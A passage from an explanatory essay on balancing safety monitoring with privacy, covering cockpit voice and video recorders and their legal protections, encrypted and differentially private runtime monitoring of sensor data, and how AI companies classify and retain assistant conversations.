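By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, therefore couldn't hear what the pilots said during the approach or after they broke it off, or listen for signs of fatigue and overwork. Investigators still found several serious safety problems, but they lacked direct evidence of how the pilots had made their decisions and what they thought they were seeing.

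The following year, the NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders and listed 14 events since 2003 in which cockpit audio had been lost. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, but it could not quantify the safety benefit.

Even 25 hours may not be enough, because the recorder keeps recording over old sound whenever the power is on. Investigators learned of the San Francisco incident after 46 hours, so the sound would have survived only if the aircraft had been powered for less than 25 of those hours. In a 2013 incident in Austin, the delay was four days.

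Preserving cockpit audio promptly would save some recordings without subjecting pilots to longer ones. The crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 landed soon after a panel blew out in January 2024, so two hours of memory would have been enough if someone had stopped the recorder in time. The loss of that audio prompted the FAA to issue new guidance on preserving recordings, according to *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026). Such guidance works only when people recognise quickly that an incident is serious, which they did not do at San Francisco.

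The longer recording also affects more people. Twenty-five hours can cover ten flights of two and a half hours each, possibly with several crews. After an incident on the last flight, investigators would have the conversations of pilots who had nothing to do with it. Some commenters on the FAA's proposal objected to this, and others feared that crews would speak less freely. That could also reduce safety, because a co-pilot who keeps quiet may fail to correct a captain's mistake. Europe has required 25-hour recorders in large new aircraft since 2021, so researchers could compare how crews talk on older and newer aircraft. The FAA decided that the investigative need outweighed the privacy concerns.

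### Who may listen

Since 1982 the US Congress has barred the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public, but the agency publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. In a lawsuit, a judge can give the parties unpublished material only after reviewing it in private and finding that they need it for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict its use. The FAA cannot use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences.

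Annex 13 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standard for releasing cockpit recordings. A country investigating an accident should not release cockpit audio, images or transcripts for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. Each country weighs benefit against harm under its own law. A country can formally declare that it departs from ICAO's provisions, as Australia and several others have done, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026).

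The ban on penalties binds the FAA but not prosecutors or airlines. In 2024 Congress ordered rules to ensure that only federal agencies and foreign accident investigators use voice recordings, and only to investigate crimes, accidents or incidents. Read literally, this would stop airlines from using them for discipline, though it explicitly allows the use of recordings in criminal investigations. Yet the FAA said in its February 2026 rule that an airline's use of its own recordings was outside the agency's jurisdiction. In practice, pilots have relied on their unions' contracts for protection from their employers.

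### Leaks and court orders

Pilots have reason to fear that cockpit recordings will be made public. After Delta Flight 1141 crashed in 1988, television news broadcast a recording of the crew chatting improperly about matters unrelated to the flight. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that Congress then stopped the media from obtaining cockpit recordings from domestic accidents. But in 2000 NBC broadcast the audio from an American Airlines flight that had crashed in Colombia five years earlier.

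A committee of airlines, manufacturers, unions and other groups that advised the FAA lists two further leaks in the *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025). They came from GOL Flight 1907, which crashed in Brazil, and Germanwings Flight 9525, which crashed in France. All three of the later cases involved accidents outside the United States. This suggests that the American restrictions have worked reasonably well at home, but they can't protect an American crew whose aircraft crashes abroad.

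Courts have also ordered disclosure. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order giving the parties in a lawsuit the cockpit voice recording from an Air Canada flight that had landed short of the runway at Halifax. The parties had to keep the recording confidential, but the order still allowed its use for something other than preventing accidents.

After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in England in 2015 and killed 11 people, the High Court ordered accident investigators to give the police film from cameras in the cockpit. It refused to release what the pilot had voluntarily told the investigators, because releasing such statements might stop people from speaking openly after accidents. The cameras were there for private use, not because a safety rule required them, so the case doesn't settle what would happen to film from a compulsory recorder.

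Keeping cockpit recordings secret also has drawbacks. An Air India airliner crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. According to the official preliminary report, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The report did not identify the speakers. Some people in the industry concluded that a pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately, while others took the denial as evidence against that.

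In July 2026 India's investigators opposed giving anyone else access to the recordings, Yadav reports in *Air India crash report likely in Oct*. The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026) reports that victims' relatives wanted to know why the investigators had released one exchange if such material had to stay secret, and how anyone could check a summary. Publishing a transcript of the relevant parts, as the NTSB does, would answer some of these questions without releasing the pilots' voices.

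### Gatekeepers for routine flight data

Airlines also analyse data from flights on which nothing went wrong. After a flight, the airline copies the measurements to a computer, and software flags events outside set limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground. Analysts then look for patterns. They might find that many crews approach one runway too fast, which would suggest a problem with the approach procedure more than with any one pilot.

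The analysts do not see the pilots' names. A gatekeeper, often a pilot chosen or approved by the union, can link a flight to its crew. If the data show a steep descent but not the reason for it, the gatekeeper can ask the pilots. The gatekeeper then gives the analysts the explanation, for example that air traffic control kept the aircraft high until late, but not the names. Since 2001 the FAA has also promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

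This design keeps information instead of deleting it and relies on one trusted person to guard it. It works less well at a small company. At a charter operator with four pilots, everyone can guess who flew to a given airport on Tuesday.

The FAA's committee considers these programmes effective at correcting unsafe habits before they cause an accident, and also mentions savings on fuel and maintenance. A fall in crashes would be harder to demonstrate. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one serious accident per five million flights, or one every ten years. If a programme halves the risk, the chance of a decade without an accident rises from 37% to 61%, so an accident-free decade would be weak evidence that the programme worked. Airlines can measure sooner whether steep descents become rarer, but this is evidence about behaviour rather than crashes, as it was in the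 truck studies that counted harsh braking.

### Would punishment reduce voluntary reports?

Instruments can't record everything that matters. A pilot who misread a chart and noticed in time may be the only person who knows. Airlines therefore run programmes in which pilots report their own mistakes in return for protection from punishment, and unions argue that pilots would stop making these reports if recordings were used to punish them.

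The committee knows of operators that have the equipment to record flight data but refuse to use it because they fear liability. This supports the general claim that fear leads to the loss of safety information. But these are companies worried about regulators and lawsuits, and the committee's members have an interest in legal protection. A dispute at American Airlines is closer to the unions' point. The airline's reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline. Even so, a failed negotiation isn't quite the same as individual pilots deciding not to report.

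A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose pilots report a share *r* of the mistakes that nobody else would notice, and that punitive monitoring lowers this to *q* but finds a share *v* of the mistakes that go unreported. The airline then learns of more mistakes than before only if

v > (r − q) / (1 − q).

If pilots report 20% of their mistakes instead of 60%, monitoring has to reveal half of the unreported mistakes to make up the loss. A recorder that investigators open only after an accident reveals almost none of them, so any fall in reporting would mean that investigators learn of fewer mistakes overall.

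Recorders do not necessarily make pilots report fewer mistakes, however. Airliners had voice recorders decades before American's programme began, and pilots still reported their mistakes. Pilots' willingness to report probably depends more on how they expect others to use a recording than on whether it exists.

### What video would add

The NTSB called for cameras in airliners in April 2000, while it was investigating the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, which killed 217 people. The Air Current recounts that the voice recorder captured a co-pilot repeating "I rely on God" while the flight data showed the engines throttled back and the aircraft diving. The NTSB attributed the crash to his actions on the controls. Egypt's authorities disputed this, partly because investigators had found no motive. The NTSB's chairman wrote that without pictures, the origin of these actions might never be settled.

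The Air India crash has left a similar gap. Investigators know that the fuel switches moved to the cut-off position and roughly what the pilots said. A camera could show whether a hand moved the switches and, if so, whose. The existing recorders are therefore not sufficient, in the sense used earlier, to establish who did what. Video of the EgyptAir cockpit might have settled the argument about the controls, but not the one about motive, because it would not show why a pilot acted.

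Supporters of cockpit video sometimes overstate how much investigators need it. The NTSB says video would have been extremely helpful in determining the crew's actions in recent crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. The last two involved the Boeing 737 MAX, and investigators found its dangerous design without video by tracing the aircraft's repeated nose-down commands to a faulty sensor reading and flight-control software. Video could have added detail about how the pilots coped with the warnings.

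Video is most useful when investigators have little other data. In a test that began in 2005 on a small FAA aircraft, the NTSB derived more than 50 measurements from cockpit images, equivalent to those from a flight data recorder. Airliners already record these directly, but light helicopters often have no such recorder. For decades, investigators couldn't establish why some Robinson helicopters broke up in flight. In 2025, Australian investigators used cockpit video and flight data to work out how the pilot's actions and the helicopter's design contributed to one of these accidents. Robinson is revising its guidance to pilots as a result.

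### The case against cameras, and what a smaller view could do

The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, argues that more and better flight data would help investigators more than pictures, which they could misinterpret. The committee's example is video of a foot on a moving rudder pedal, which doesn't show whether the pilot is pushing the pedal or the pedal is moving the foot. This is a good reason to check video against other evidence, such as a measurement of the force on the pedal, but not to go without it, since data and audio can mislead too.

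Another objection is that being filmed could make pilots fly worse. In a 2006 study that the committee cites, the British aviation regulator noted that monitoring can impair performance on complex tasks. The reviews of workplace monitoring found almost no average effect on performance, but they covered mostly simpler jobs. A flight simulator trial with and without a visible camera could measure the effect before anyone required cameras in airliners.

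The committee opposed requiring image recorders in airliners, mainly because the law doesn't protect the pictures well enough. It preferred recording what appears on the pilots' screens and which switches the pilots use. This would protect privacy much better than video, but it would not have answered the main question about the Air India crash, because investigators already knew that the switches had moved.

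A camera behind the pilots, pointed at their hands and the instruments, would come closer to balancing safety and privacy. If the FAA ever requires cameras, the committee wants it to rule out rear-facing ones, which would film the pilots' faces, and any view that explicitly identifies the crew. The committee says research found no benefit from rear-facing cameras for observing crew behavior. Investigators would therefore lose little if faces were left out, and leaked film would be less distressing for relatives. The film would still show which pilot did what, which investigators want to know, because each pilot has an assigned seat.

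For charter helicopters, the same committee recommended both cameras and cockpit audio. The lack of other data explains part of the difference, and The Air Current points out that most pilots of small aircraft have no union. The committee also wanted operators to use the helicopter video to evaluate crews regularly, which is a much broader use than accident investigation and close to what airline pilots fear from their own employers.

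### Where the rules stand in 2026

American airliners built since 16 May 2025 must have 25-hour voice recorders, and older airliners must have them by May 2030. The FAA's 2026 rule extends the requirement to newly built smaller aircraft that already need a voice recorder, by February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight.

No major aviation authority requires cockpit video in airliners. A 2023 bill in the US House of Representatives would have required it, but the provision was dropped within weeks. In March 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada closed its recommendation for cockpit cameras, made after a fire caused the 1998 crash of a Swissair flight that killed 229 people. The board still believes cameras would substantially improve investigations, but it saw little prospect of international agreement and rated the remaining risk as low because investigators have other recordings.

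The debate returned on 30 September, when a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with an axe, allegedly to crash the aircraft. Bloomberg's *Flydubai incident renews debate over cockpit video recorders* (2026) reports that the jet fell more than 14,000 feet in less than 30 seconds. A recorder could not have stopped him, and the prospect of being filmed is unlikely to deter someone who expects to die. Someone watching live from the ground would have had half a minute to act. Airline executives acknowledged that rogue pilots are hard to guard against (Payne and Plucinska, 2026, *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*).

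The case for cockpit video therefore rests on what investigators could learn from it. The Independent's *Air India crash reignites decades-old debate* reports that Willie Walsh, head of the airlines' international trade association, supports cameras for this reason. To win over pilots, regulators would have to guarantee that the footage stays with investigators wherever an aircraft crashes, and the FAA can do so only for the United States.

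## Checking safety rules without seeing the data

Pilots have to trust the people who hold a cockpit recording to obey the rules on its use. Cryptography can reduce the need for this kind of trust by letting a monitor check whether a system has followed a safety rule without being able to read the data. The usefulness of such a check depends mainly on how long it takes and who learns the result.

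### A rule for blood sugar

Runtime verification checks a running system's outputs against a specification as they arrive. In *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues (2022) tested encrypted versions of it on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose sensors gave a reading every minute. One of their rules is, in effect, that if the reading falls below 64 milligrams per decilitre, it must return to 64 or above within 25 minutes.

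To check this rule, a monitor has to remember only one number, the count of low readings in a row. Each low reading adds one to the count, and any other reading resets it to zero. Two functions describe the whole check:

new state = next(old state, reading)

verdict = flag(old state, reading)

Here the state is the count. The flag is 1, meaning a violation, if the reading is below 64 and the count is already 25.

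An ordinary monitor receives all 1,440 readings a day, and someone could use them to work out when the patient eats or misses an insulin dose. The patient's device could check the rule itself, but then a clinic or an inspector would have to trust the result.

Sometimes whoever runs the monitor wants to keep the rule secret too. Banno and colleagues point out that a rule may be a company's property or contain figures learned from other patients' data. Henzinger and colleagues argue that people can't distort their work to meet a measure they don't know. They cite the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England, where financial targets led to the neglect of patients.

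A secret rule creates its own privacy risk, because patients can't tell what the monitor is checking. Even if the monitor receives only one yes or no per reading, that is 1,440 answers a day, and a clinic could choose a rule that reveals something about the patient's habits. An independent body could approve the rule in advance without disclosing it to the patient's device.

### How a garbled circuit hides its inputs

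Henzinger and colleagues use garbled circuits, a technique from the 1980s usually credited to Andrew Yao. Engineers first turn the rule into a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The last gate for the glucose rule could be an AND gate whose left input is 1 if the current reading is low and whose right input is 1 if the previous 25 readings were all low.

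The patient's device makes up two random strings for each wire of this gate, one to stand for 0 and one to stand for 1. Call them L0 and L1 for the left input, R0 and R1 for the right input, and S0 and S1 for the output. The device then encrypts the correct output string four times, once for each combination of inputs, using the two matching input strings as keys:

| Left input | Right input | Output of AND | Encrypted string | Keys that open it |
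|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | S0 | L0 and R0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | S0 | L0 and R1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | S0 | L1 and R0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | S1 | L1 and R1 |

The device shuffles the four encrypted strings and sends them to the monitor, along with the two keys for the actual inputs and a note that S0 means 0 and S1 means 1. Suppose the current reading is low but the previous 25 were not all low. The monitor then receives L1 and R0. It tries them together on all four encrypted strings. Only one decrypts properly, which the monitor can recognise from a fixed pattern at the end, and it contains S0, so the patient has not broken the rule. Because the keys are random strings, the monitor can't tell that L1 stands for 1 or that R0 stands for 0. If the output is 1, the monitor can infer that both inputs were 1, but anyone who knows the rule could infer that from the result alone.

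In a larger circuit, one gate's output string serves as a key for the next gate. The monitor processes the gates in order without being able to interpret the strings, and the device reveals only what the final ones mean. If the monitor also has a secret input, a procedure called oblivious transfer lets it get the key for that input without revealing to the device which key it took.

### One message per reading

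An ordinary garbled circuit is safe to use only once. If the device used the same strings for every reading, the monitor could tell when a value repeated, and it could eventually collect both keys for a wire and open rows it shouldn't. Checking the glucose rule also requires carrying the count from one reading to the next without revealing it to the monitor.

Henzinger and colleagues solve both problems by generating new random strings for each reading, except on the wires that carry the count. On those wires, the output strings from one reading become the input strings for the next. The monitor therefore finishes each round with the keys it needs for the next, and those keys don't reveal the count. After the initial setup, the device sends one message per reading and needs no reply, which suits sensors that can transmit but not receive.

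The device has to prepare encrypted strings for the monitor's circuit without knowing its wiring, which would reveal the secret rule. The monitor builds the circuit entirely from NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1, so every gate looks the same to the device. The protocol then uses the fact that exponents can be applied in either order, so (g^a)^t equals (g^t)^a. The monitor assigns a random number g to a gate's output and g^t to the input that it feeds, and keeps t secret. The device raises all these numbers to one secret power to stand for 0 and to another to stand for 1. If the monitor opens a gate and finds g^a, it raises this to the power t to get the key for the next gate. With suitable numbers, and under a standard assumption in cryptography, the device can't tell which g belongs with which g^t, so it learns how many gates there are but not how they connect.

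### How long the check takes

Henzinger and colleagues timed the secret-rule version on a personal computer. A rule that glucose must never exceed 350 during a ten-hour period needed 118 gates and took 0.24 seconds per reading. They also tested a rule that an office building must never hold fewer type A employees than type B. An employer might use such a rule to keep at least as many trained staff as trainees in the building. The rule needed 7,127 gates and took 18.94 seconds per update.

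Banno and colleagues use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The patient's device encrypts each reading and sends it to the server, which applies its secret rule and returns an encrypted result that only the device can read. Each encrypted number contains random noise, which grows as the server calculates. Too much noise would prevent the device from decrypting the result, so the server has to reduce it regularly in a slow step called bootstrapping.

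One of their two methods checked the 350 limit in 0.18 seconds per reading and the other in about 24 seconds, on a much more powerful computer than Henzinger and colleagues used. Both finish before the next reading arrives. A small, cheap computer needed between 0.04 and 1.5 seconds to encrypt each reading, depending on the model.

Henzinger and colleagues, who designed a competing method, extrapolate that the method of Banno and colleagues would take ten hours per update for the building rule. Banno's method needs a separate state for every possible combination of the two counts, which means at least four billion states and makes it impractical for such rules. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) extends the method to a richer language for rules about numerical signals, but not to rules with so many states.

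The two methods also send the verdict to different parties. With homomorphic encryption, the patient's device receives the verdict that glucose has been too high, but the company running the server does not. This suits a patient who wants to use a company's secret rule without revealing any data to the company, but not an inspector or a relative who is supposed to call an ambulance. With the protocol of Henzinger and colleagues, the monitor receives the verdict and can act on it.

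### Splitting the data among several computers

A newer approach avoids most of the heavy cryptography by dividing the monitor's work among several computers. *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) uses secret sharing, which splits each value into pieces that look random on their own. Suppose the secret is 143 and all arithmetic wraps round at 256. The device picks two random numbers, 87 and 201, and chooses the third so that all three add up to 143, which gives 111 (the total is 399, and 399 − 256 = 143). It sends one number to each of three computers. Any two of the numbers together give no information about the secret.

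The computers can add secret values without revealing them, because each adds its own pieces. For the building rule, they can keep a running count of entries and exits this way. Multiplying two secrets, or checking whether one count is larger than another, is harder and requires them to exchange messages. They also store the remembered state in pieces and reassemble only the verdict.

| Method | Who learns the verdict | Glucose rule, per reading | Building rule, per update |
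|---|---|---|---|
| Banno and colleagues | The patient's device | 0.18 or about 24 s | About 10 hours (estimated) |
| Henzinger and colleagues, secret rule | The monitor | 0.24 s | 18.94 s |
| Karimi and colleagues | The monitor's computers | 0.08 s (a similar rule) | 0.07 to 0.18 s |

This speed depends on the computers not sharing what they hold. Karimi and colleagues describe a design that protects the data as long as one computer is honest, but their tests used a different form of secret sharing and assumed that no two of the three computers would pool their information. If one company ran all three, it could read all the data. A hospital, a patients' association and a regulator could each run one, but they would have to keep the computers working together day and night.

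### Which hazards can wait

In the earlier robot example, the worker and the machine approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. A check that takes 0.07 seconds would add 0.18 m to the required distance, a 0.24-second check would add 0.62 m, and a 19-second check would add 49 m. A European car must warn a distracted driver within 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, so the 0.24-second check would fit within that limit but the 19-second check would not.

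However, the robot and the car do not need an outside monitor to respond immediately, because each can act on its own sensors and delete the data. An encrypted check is more useful to an outsider who wants evidence that the robot has kept its distance, and who can wait until the evening for the result. It is also fast enough for hazards that develop over minutes, such as falling blood sugar or someone lying on the floor, when help will take much longer to arrive than the result.

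The check also has to process data at least as fast as the sensor records it. Otherwise, the delay grows for as long as the sensor runs.

### Fall detection on encrypted data

Mainali and Shepherd's fall detector, which splits a wearable sensor's readings among several servers, shows how secrecy can change a detector's design. They first used two common measures of movement: the overall size of the acceleration, and the gap between its largest and smallest values during three quarters of a second. The first requires square roots and the second requires comparisons, and both make the servers exchange many messages. In the fastest arrangement, each result took about 1.1 seconds.

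They then tried sums of the changes from one reading to the next, which the servers can calculate with far fewer messages. This cut the time to 0.37 seconds. With the same type of classifier, sensitivity rose from 69% to 81%, and the share of alarms that were real barely changed (78% and 77%). Uploading the data took another 0.4 seconds, which hardly matters to someone waiting for an ambulance, but Mainali and Shepherd leave it out when they say that the system finishes within the time it takes to record the readings.

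Accuracy is a bigger problem. The data came from seven volunteers aged 21 to 55, and the figures seem to come from testing the models in ordinary software before moving them to the encrypted system. The most sensitive version detected 90% of falls, and 72.5% of its alarms were real. The published figures imply that it raised an alarm for roughly 6% of the periods without a fall. With 115,200 periods in a day, that would mean about 7,000 false alarms daily. The number could be lower in real use, because people sit and sleep more than they did in the test and a finished product would probably check several periods before raising an alarm. Encryption hides the data but doesn't make the detector more accurate.

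Radar data also contain more personal information than a fall detector needs. Lahr and colleagues thought that identifying people from such data would take substantial effort. In *mmFHE*, Ahmed, Gao and colleagues (2026) identified people using a standard classifier and raw radar recordings of 12 people making hand gestures. The classifier identified the person 99.9% of the time within the same session, and 78.6% of the time when the person made gestures it hadn't seen in training. Telling 12 people apart is much easier than finding one person in a city, but it would be enough to distinguish the residents of a small care home from their visitors.

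To protect such data, Ahmed and colleagues run the whole radar analysis on a server under homomorphic encryption. Gesture recognition was 84.5% accurate, compared with 84.7% without encryption. Measuring pulse and breathing took 1.21 seconds for every ten seconds of data, but recognising gestures took 5.76 seconds for every three seconds of data. On a single graphics processor, the result for a gesture made at the end of the first hour would arrive about 55 minutes late. More processors could prevent this backlog, but each result would still take nearly six seconds. For pulse and breathing, the device also had to upload 22 megabytes every ten seconds, or about 190 gigabytes a day.

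Ahmed and colleagues did not test fall detection. *An Ensembled Penalized Federated Learning Framework for Falling People Detection* (2025) describes a fall-detection system that encrypts what devices send to a server but runs the detection on unencrypted data, because calculating with encrypted data takes too much computing power. For most homes, it would be simpler to analyse the radar data on the device, as the small circuit board tested by Oh and colleagues does. Mainali and Shepherd give one good safety reason for using servers anyway. A company can correct a faulty algorithm on a server for everyone at once, whereas thousands of devices in people's homes may never receive the update.

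Encrypted analysis on a server also leaves some information exposed. The operator can see when a device sends data, so a nightly gap may show when the wearer takes it off to sleep. Mainali and Shepherd's system also reveals to the servers when someone falls, because the servers have to call for help.

### Revealing how close the danger is

A yes-or-no verdict gives no warning before a violation. *Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025) uses garbled circuits to calculate a rule's robustness, which measures how far the data are from breaking it. If glucose must never fall below 70 and the readings are 95, 82 and 74, the robustness is 74 − 70 = 4. If the next reading is 61, the robustness falls to −9. A clinic that sees the robustness falling from 25 to 4 can act before the patient is in danger.

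The more informative result also reveals more. Both sides learn the robustness and anything they can infer from it, though the protocol guarantees that they learn nothing else. In this example, a clinic that knows the limit is 70 can work out that the patient's lowest reading was 74, and a patient who knows that reading and suspects that the rule is a simple lower limit can work out the limit. More complicated rules are harder to reconstruct, but repeated results would provide more clues. Rounding the result to "safe", "close" or "broken" would reveal less and still give a warning.

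Speed is a problem here too. In software, the method took about one second to check ten readings against a fairly simple rule, and the time rose steeply with the number of readings. The two sides must also agree in advance on a maximum number of readings. Koll and colleagues conclude that the method is practical only for short records or simple rules unless manufacturers build it into hardware. They propose using it in air traffic control for drones, so that an authority could check flights without learning the operators' routes, but even a one-second delay may be too long to prevent a collision.

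### What encryption cannot guarantee

If everyone follows the protocol, an encrypted monitor produces the same verdict as an ordinary one would from the same data, but the data can still be wrong. Mainali and Shepherd assume that the sensor readings are genuine, and Koll and colleagues mention that hackers might send false measurements to make everything look normal. A person watching the video would notice the wet tissue that patients at Broadmoor put over the camera, but an encrypted monitor would detect it only if its rule checked for a blocked lens. A sensor can digitally sign each reading, which prevents anyone from changing the reading afterwards but not from attaching the sensor to somebody else.

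Participants may also break the protocol. Henzinger, Koll, Karimi and their colleagues all assume that everyone follows the agreed steps, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. But a company under inspection may have a reason to cheat. In Henzinger and colleagues' protocol, the company's system prepares the encrypted strings and tells the monitor what the two final ones mean, so a dishonest company could label both "rule kept". Banno and colleagues allow for a dishonest device, but only to stop it from discovering the secret rule. Only the device learns the verdict, so its owner can choose not to report a violation.

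Henzinger and colleagues suggest adding checks that have some chance of catching a cheat in each round, so that over many rounds the monitor will very likely catch someone who cheats all the time. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a cheat, someone who cheats in 50 rounds has about a 0.5% chance of escaping. But a company might need to lie only once, in the round when its system breaks the rule, and it would then have a 90% chance of escaping.

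An encrypted monitor also leaves investigators little evidence. In Karimi and colleagues' protocol, the computers reconstruct only the verdicts. After an accident, investigators would find a long series of "rule kept" followed by one "rule broken", with nothing to show what led up to it. If the rule didn't cover the danger, they would find no violation. Without readable data, a manager can't look up anyone's breaks, which prevents function creep, but engineers also can't find out why an alarm was false. The operator could keep its own sealed log for investigators, but someone would have to guard the key, as a gatekeeper guards pilots' names.

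### Adding noise to published figures

The methods described so far hide data from the monitor. A monitor that people trust with their data may still reveal something about them when it publishes statistics. Differential privacy limits what the statistics reveal by adding random noise to them. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2026) builds this technique into software that continuously checks and summarises a system's data.

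Their definition compares two sets of data, D and D′, that differ in a single event, such as one car journey. Write K for the randomised calculation and S for any set of possible results. The calculation is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P(K(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D′) is in S).

At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of the event as with another. Someone who sees the published figures therefore can't be confident which version is true. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

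The amount of noise depends on the query sensitivity, which is the most that changing one event can alter the published results in total. (This is different from a detector's sensitivity to real dangers.) The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, and the average size of the noise is the query sensitivity divided by ε.

Finkbeiner and Scheerer give the example of a company that publishes a daily average of its customers' ratings. After some adjustment, each rating lies between 0 and 17. Each average covers three days, so one rating affects three averages, and the query sensitivity is 3 × 17 = 51. If the monitor adds noise of this size to the total of 1,000 ratings and then divides by 1,000, the average is typically off by only about 0.05. With only three ratings, the average would typically be off by 17, the whole width of the scale. Differential privacy therefore gives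 much more accurate averages for large groups than for small ones.

The company also wants to publish the highest and lowest daily average so far. A single rating could affect these two values forever, so protecting them separately might require unlimited noise. Finkbeiner and Scheerer's software adds noise to the daily averages, then calculates the highest and lowest from the noisy values. This is safe because no calculation on the noisy values can undo the protection.

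They also tested the software on a service where simulated passengers report their trips and the monitor publishes how crowded three bus lines are at each hour. At ε = 1, the published figures closely matched the true ones during the day but varied more at night, when there were fewer passengers to hide each report among.

The protection covers only one event at a time. As Finkbeiner and Scheerer put it, it can hide a single detour by a car but not the daily commute to work. The effects of several events multiply, so if a driver makes the same trip on 20 working days, the limit rises from about 2.7 to about 485 million, which is practically no protection. Their software can protect a longer run of events by adding more noise. Another option is to combine each person's data into a single event first, so that the noise hides everything about that person.

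### Why noise cannot protect an individual alarm

If a safety monitor also added noise to its alarms, so that nobody could be sure whether a particular person had an emergency, the alarms would be useless. This follows from the definition of differential privacy.

Suppose D contains an emergency and D′ is the same except that a harmless event takes its place. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% stays silent in 10% of emergencies. By the definition, silence can be at most e^ε times as likely after the harmless event as after the emergency. At ε = 1,

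P(silence after a harmless event) ≤ e × 0.1 ≈ 0.27.

The detector must therefore raise a false alarm in at least 1 − 0.1e, or about 73%, of harmless cases. In general, a detector with sensitivity s must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − e^ε(1 − s), and also of at least s / e^ε, because the definition limits alarms in the same way as silence. The larger of these two figures applies:

| ε | Most that one event can multiply the chance of any result | Lowest possible false-alarm rate at 90% sensitivity |
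|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 89% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 26% |
| 3 | 20 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.6% |

In the busy swimming pool described earlier, with 10 emergencies among 100,000 submersions, setting ε to 1 would give a lifeguard nearly 73,000 false alarms and nine real ones. For half the alarms to be real, ε would have to be at least 9.2. One event could then make an alarm almost 10,000 times as likely, which would leave almost no privacy protection.

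Better engineering can't get round this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy and applies to every possible detector. Delaying the alarm or raising it in stages doesn't help either, because the limit covers everything the recipient sees. An alarm is useful because it lets the recipient tell an emergency from an ordinary moment, and differential privacy at a low ε prevents anyone from doing that reliably.

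### Where noise is useful

There seems to be no reason to hide an emergency from the lifeguard. The alarm is meant to alert someone who can help, so only the statistics that the pool later publishes seem to need noise. Finkbeiner and Scheerer designed their software in a similar way, trusting the monitor with the raw data and protecting only what the monitor makes public.

Adding noise to the published statistics doesn't protect swimmers whom a false alarm brings to the lifeguard's attention, and it can't stop someone who receives a real alarm from misusing it. Fewer false alarms and strict limits on who receives the real ones would protect swimmers more.

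Even for statistics, the amount of noise depends on what the publisher wants to hide. The Japanese care home had 74 falls among seven residents. To hide any single fall at ε = 1, the home would add noise with an average size of one fall, which hardly affects the total. To hide whether a particular resident fell at all, it would have to scale the noise to the most falls one resident might have. If it counted at most 20 falls per resident, the noise would have an average size of 20 falls, more than a quarter of the total.

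Noise most distorts figures about rare failures, which matter a great deal for safety. Suppose hospitals publish how many emergencies their monitors missed, after adding random noise that raises or lowers each figure by an average of one. A hospital that missed none would publish a figure of two or more about 7% of the time, and one that missed two could easily appear to have missed none. Across 100 hospitals with a combined 300 missed emergencies, most of the noise would cancel out, and the total would typically be within about 5% of the truth. Noisy figures can show whether a type of monitor works across the country, but an inspector deciding whether one hospital is safe needs the exact number, with legal limits on its use like those that protect cockpit recordings.

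## Conversations with AI assistants

A monitor can check encrypted blood sugar readings because it applies an exact rule, but nobody has an exact rule for recognising a conversation that will end in a shooting or a cyberattack. A novelist and a future attacker can ask an AI assistant the same question, so software, and sometimes a person, has to read the words in context, and those words are often private. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) checked 5,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found that about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

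### From an automatic check to a report to the police

Classifiers, programs that score each exchange for signs of harm, cover more conversations than any other check. They can block a reply immediately, and they work without the company storing the exchange. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run them even for business customers with "zero data retention", an agreement to discard conversations once the assistant has replied.

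Other software looks for patterns across many exchanges, which requires the company or the customer to store them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and mainly affected businesses that previously had zero retention. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

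Companies store consumers' chats for longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. But if software has flagged the chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A mistaken flag can therefore stay on someone's record for years. Google's privacy notice for its Gemini assistant stated in 2025 that the company could keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deleted them, though separately from the user's account.

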